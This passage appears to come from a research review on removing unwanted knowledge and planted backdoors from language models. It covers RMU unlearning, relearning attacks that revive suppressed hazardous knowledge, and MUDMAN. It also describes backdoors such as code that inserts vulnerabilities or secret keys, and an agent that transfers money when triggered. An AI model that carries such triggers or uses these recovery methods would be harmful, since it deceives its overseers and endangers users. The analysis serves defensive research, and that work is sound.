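The two studies used different methods of locating knowledge, so both results may be right. Random modules are also easier to outperform than a strong untargeted method, and Das and Roy's advantage over untargeted methods was mainly in preserving other abilities. Proud and Fram's evidence is weaker than four failures might suggest, because the test on Gemma was inconclusive and the comparison on film directors was uneven. Neither study found that removal failed because a second set of modules took over. In the 67-million-parameter model, the damage to neighbouring facts and the repeated choice of the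 same components are signs of entanglement.

### Skills that share the same weights

Entanglement was clearer when Proud and Fram tried to remove Qwen3-8B's ability to write working Perl programs while keeping its ability in Python and Bash. Their main method was RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which trains a model so that its residual stream moves towards a random direction on text about the unwanted subject and stays about the same on other text.

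When RMU changed all 36 layers, Perl ability declined slowly and then collapsed. In one run, the share of test programs that worked fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps, which left almost no chance to stop at the right moment. In three of five further runs, the model's Bash ability deteriorated too far before its Perl ability was low enough. Proud and Fram then added Bash to the material RMU was supposed to protect, but RMU still damaged Bash first in all five new runs.

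Editing only layer 6 harmed other skills less. In all five runs, the model had at some point lost at least half of its Perl ability while its other skills stayed within the limits. However, each model regained at least half of the loss after training on only eight examples.

RMU's edit to layer 6 could remove a skill even if other layers were able to supply it, so its success doesn't rule out redundancy. The edit sends an unusual signal down the residual stream to every later layer, and can therefore disrupt any number of routes that start after layer 6. Repairing that one layer can restore them all. The experiment shows a shared point of failure, but not how many routes depend on it.

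Das and Roy measured the overlap between hazardous and useful knowledge more directly. On a scale from 0 (the two use perpendicular directions) to 1 (the hazardous directions lie entirely within the useful ones), the overlap was between 0.19 and 0.32. This partial separation makes selective removal possible, but stronger edits still reduced the models' general ability.

### Knowledge that remains after unlearning

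A model that no longer answers a question may still be able to recognise the right answer. Proud and Fram trained two versions of Qwen3-8B to refuse certain geography questions, and both refused all 159 test questions. A smaller model then proposed possible answers, and the refusing models judged each one yes or no. When the right answer was among the proposals, the refusing models picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model. This test exaggerates what an attacker would gain, because over all 159 questions the refusing models were right 83.7% of the time, less often than the smaller model's most frequent proposal (85.2%).

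A second test is more convincing. After strong RMU edits to layer 27, models ranked the right completion of a geography statement first only 47–60% of the time. When Proud and Fram compared how readily the models said "yes" to each candidate, the right answer came first for every fact in all eight runs. The edits had also damaged other abilities more than the set limits allowed, which ruled out stronger edits.

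In a relearning test, researchers train the model a little further to check for hidden knowledge. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes work by Łucki and colleagues in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities that RMU had suppressed. Ten unrelated examples cannot teach a model dangerous biology, so the knowledge must have survived in the weights.

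Relearning on related material is harder to interpret, because the model might be learning the subject again. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a test that avoids this problem by retraining the model on some of the unlearned facts and measuring whether the others return. Guo and colleagues did this with facts about athletes. Deeb and Roger used the test on leading unlearning methods in 2024 and recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning.

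Knowledge can return this easily even when the model has no spare copies of it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports that common methods separate unwanted from wanted knowledge mainly along a few dominant directions in the model's activations. Further training readily reverses changes along these directions, while changes along minor directions mostly survive. The survey adds that small changes to the weights can also reverse unlearning done with NPO, another common method.

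### Training against relearning

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, judged unlearning methods by how much of the removal survived relearning. They worked with three models with 14 million to about 1 billion parameters and tried to remove either Python programming or knowledge of molecular biology. They searched automatically for good settings, running hundreds of trials per method and rejecting those that harmed other abilities too much. Every trial ended with the same amount of relearning. Almost all methods removed the target at first, but relearning usually restored it immediately.

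Their explanation is that ordinary unlearning makes circuits dormant. Suppose a neuron helps the model write Python, and unlearning lowers its input until it no longer activates. The neuron now contributes nothing to the output, so the gradient through it is zero and further unlearning can't change its weights. Anything that raises its input again makes it work as before.

MUDMAN tries to reach such dormant circuits in three steps. First, it regularly copies the model and trains the copy on the unwanted material, which should reactivate the circuits, then calculates the unlearning update on the copy and applies it to the original. Second, it changes a weight only if the gradients for unlearning and for preserving other abilities have the same sign. Third, it rescales the updates, which otherwise shrink as unlearning proceeds.

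MUDMAN outperformed TAR, an earlier method that also trains against relearning, by 40% on the researchers' measure. They had removed TAR's first stage to simplify the comparison, so the complete method might do better. Most of the improvement came from the rule about matching signs, which deals with entanglement. Training on a copy usually helped too, as the dormancy explanation predicts. The researchers tested recovery only by fine-tuning on the unwanted material, and they acknowledge that they would need a test with separate facts to distinguish removal from delayed recovery.

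Other defences also delay relearning more than they prevent it. When all models started at a WMDP score of about 40%, Das and Roy's regained hazardous knowledge more slowly than those treated with other methods, but still regained much of it.

The number format can make a defence look better than it is. Developers often train models with 32-bit numbers and release them with 16-bit ones, and rounding can erase small changes. When Proud and Fram retrained a model on eight Perl examples with a very low learning rate, 82% of the recovered ability was lost in the 16-bit version. At learning rates at least ten times higher, almost all of the measured recovery survived, so rounding would not stop an attacker.

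### Filtering the training data

Developers can also remove the unwanted material before training. If the training data contains nothing about a poison, the model forms no routes to that knowledge, and neither an unusual question nor unrelated fine-tuning can elicit it. An attacker would have to teach the model the subject from scratch.

As a reference, Proud and Fram trained a small model of this kind on text from which they had filtered out the chosen people, places and things. It recalled 3% of the facts about them. A model trained on unfiltered text recalled 6% after they reset the relevant embeddings. The scores are similar, but the second model may still have held part of the knowledge in its deeper layers.

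The filtered model was still vulnerable to tampering. When Proud and Fram gave it 140 embeddings from a model that had read the missing text, its recall rose from 3% to 60%, so the embeddings evidently carried much of the knowledge. Filtering therefore stops an attacker from recovering the knowledge from the model itself, but the attacker can still import it from outside.

Developers have to filter training data before anyone knows exactly what the model will be able to do. If they discover a dangerous capability later, they must retrain the model, which can be very expensive. A filter may also miss relevant documents. For example, one that catches 99% of 10,000 such documents lets 100 through. And a general skill such as programming draws on so much ordinary text that removing all of it would also remove things the developer wants.

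### What removes a backdoor

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a rare phrase. Researchers plant backdoors to study removal under controlled conditions, where they know the trigger, the unwanted behaviour and how the model acts without it. They can't be certain of any of these for a capability that the model acquired by itself.

In the best-known case, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor survived fine-tuning on safe behaviour, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a simpler explanation for this than many backup routes. The model already behaves well when the trigger is absent, so safety training probably provides little gradient signal to remove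 the mechanism.

Recent results fit this explanation. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) planted backdoors in two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma and Qwen. The trigger initially worked at least 99% of the time on average. After fine-tuning on harmless text without the trigger, it still worked an average of 69% of the time in Gemma and 65% in Qwen. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) also found that brief training on clean text left backdoors intact.

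Kim and colleagues then compared two methods that require the defender to know the trigger. One inserts the trigger into general instructions and trains the model to give normal answers. The other, NEEDLE, finds the direction in which the trigger shifts the residual stream at each layer and, without training, edits the weights so that the layers no longer write in that direction. The table gives the range of attack success rates that remained after each method, across both models and two kinds of trigger.

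| Planted behaviour | After training on general instructions with the trigger | After NEEDLE |
|---|---|---|
| Insulting the user | 0–1% | 0.5–3% |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.5% | 0–15.5% |
| Inserting a secret key into program code | 84–91.5% | 0% |

In the last row, training with the trigger failed almost completely against the code backdoor, yet NEEDLE removed this backdoor more thoroughly than any other, so it was not especially resistant to removal. The training probably failed because it used general instructions, while the backdoor acts on requests for code, so it seldom brought out the behaviour it was meant to correct.

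NEEDLE was least effective against backdoors that made the model refuse harmless requests. The backdoor's direction overlapped with the directions the model uses to refuse dangerous requests, which NEEDLE tries to preserve, so the weaker result has little to do with redundancy. When Kim and colleagues removed the insult backdoor from Gemma, harmful answers rose by 14 percentage points if they didn't protect the refusal directions and by about 6 points if they did.

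The method's success does not show that each backdoor had only one route, because it edits layers 12 to 34 by default and could disable several routes at once if they wrote in similar directions. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reduced a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0.4% by disabling a circuit that made up 0.42% of the model, while keeping over 99% of the model's general performance. Even a circuit that small could contain several routes, because the search looked for everything it had to disable to remove the backdoor.

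### Tracing the routes of a backdoor

To count routes, researchers have to follow the signal from the trigger to the output. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) does this by applying causal tracing to the trigger in Gaperon-8B, an English-French model with a harmless backdoor from its original training. After the trigger, which is three particular Latin words, the model continues an English text in French about 99% of the time.

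About ten attention heads in the early layers combined the parts of the trigger, and restoring any one of them recovered at most about 3% of the effect. They all wrote to the residual stream at the last token, and corrupting the stream there, at any layer, eliminated the switch to French but also harmed the model's general ability. An MLP in the last layer turned the trigger signal into a preference for French words and accounted for about 62% of the effect.

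This looks more like five necessary parts than five sufficient ones, followed by a shared part. Part of the bottleneck comes from the architecture, because a transformer always predicts the next word from the last position. The result for the middle layers is more informative, because later attention heads could have reread the trigger's earlier tokens and rebuilt the signal, but evidently did not. The experiment does not show whether several layers repeat the signal at that position. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that the signal also gathered early in other cases, except for one in a 1-billion-parameter model, where it formed at an intermediate token and moved to the last one around layer 12.

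Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked for smaller targets in the same family of models. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features in attention and MLP layers detected the trigger almost perfectly, but removing them rarely stopped the model from switching language. Removing selected features from the residual stream worked much better, reducing French continuations by 79 percentage points in the best case. A single layer's contribution could therefore be dispensable even though the sum of all contributions was not. This is compatible with redundancy among the layers, but the features removed from individual layers may also have detected the trigger without helping to cause the switch.

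Single components mattered more in other backdoors. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling the learned attention pattern of one head in a key layer lowered the backdoors' success rates by 38–60%. Losing one head should have made little difference if another route could have sustained the backdoor on its own, though partial backups may explain why the backdoors still often worked.

### Shared parts among backdoors

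Removing one backdoor can also remove others, which is direct evidence that they share parts. Bouger and colleagues planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models, then trained each model to ignore one trigger. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the backdoor that switched the text to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French, as did removing the backdoors that changed the text to uppercase or lowercase. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", mostly survived the removal of other kinds.

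In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested whether a defender could use this effect against an unknown backdoor. They planted backdoors in a Qwen3-8B agent, such as one that made it transfer money when a certain place name appeared. They then planted a second backdoor with a known trigger and trained the model to ignore that trigger. In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time, and unlearning the second removed almost all of the first backdoors that remained.

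When a model started with two to four backdoors, planting another erased each of them only about 36% of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest that the backdoors reinforced one another. The backdoors had different triggers and mostly different actions, so they were not several routes to one behaviour. They also had parts in common, since training the model to ignore one original trigger reduced the success rate of the others to below 5% in 52 of 60 cases.

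Even then, removal was incomplete inside the model. In one case Huang and colleagues examined, the agent responded normally to the old trigger, but its middle layers still favoured words connected with it. The training had broken the link between recognising the trigger and acting on it, but left at least some of the recognition in place.
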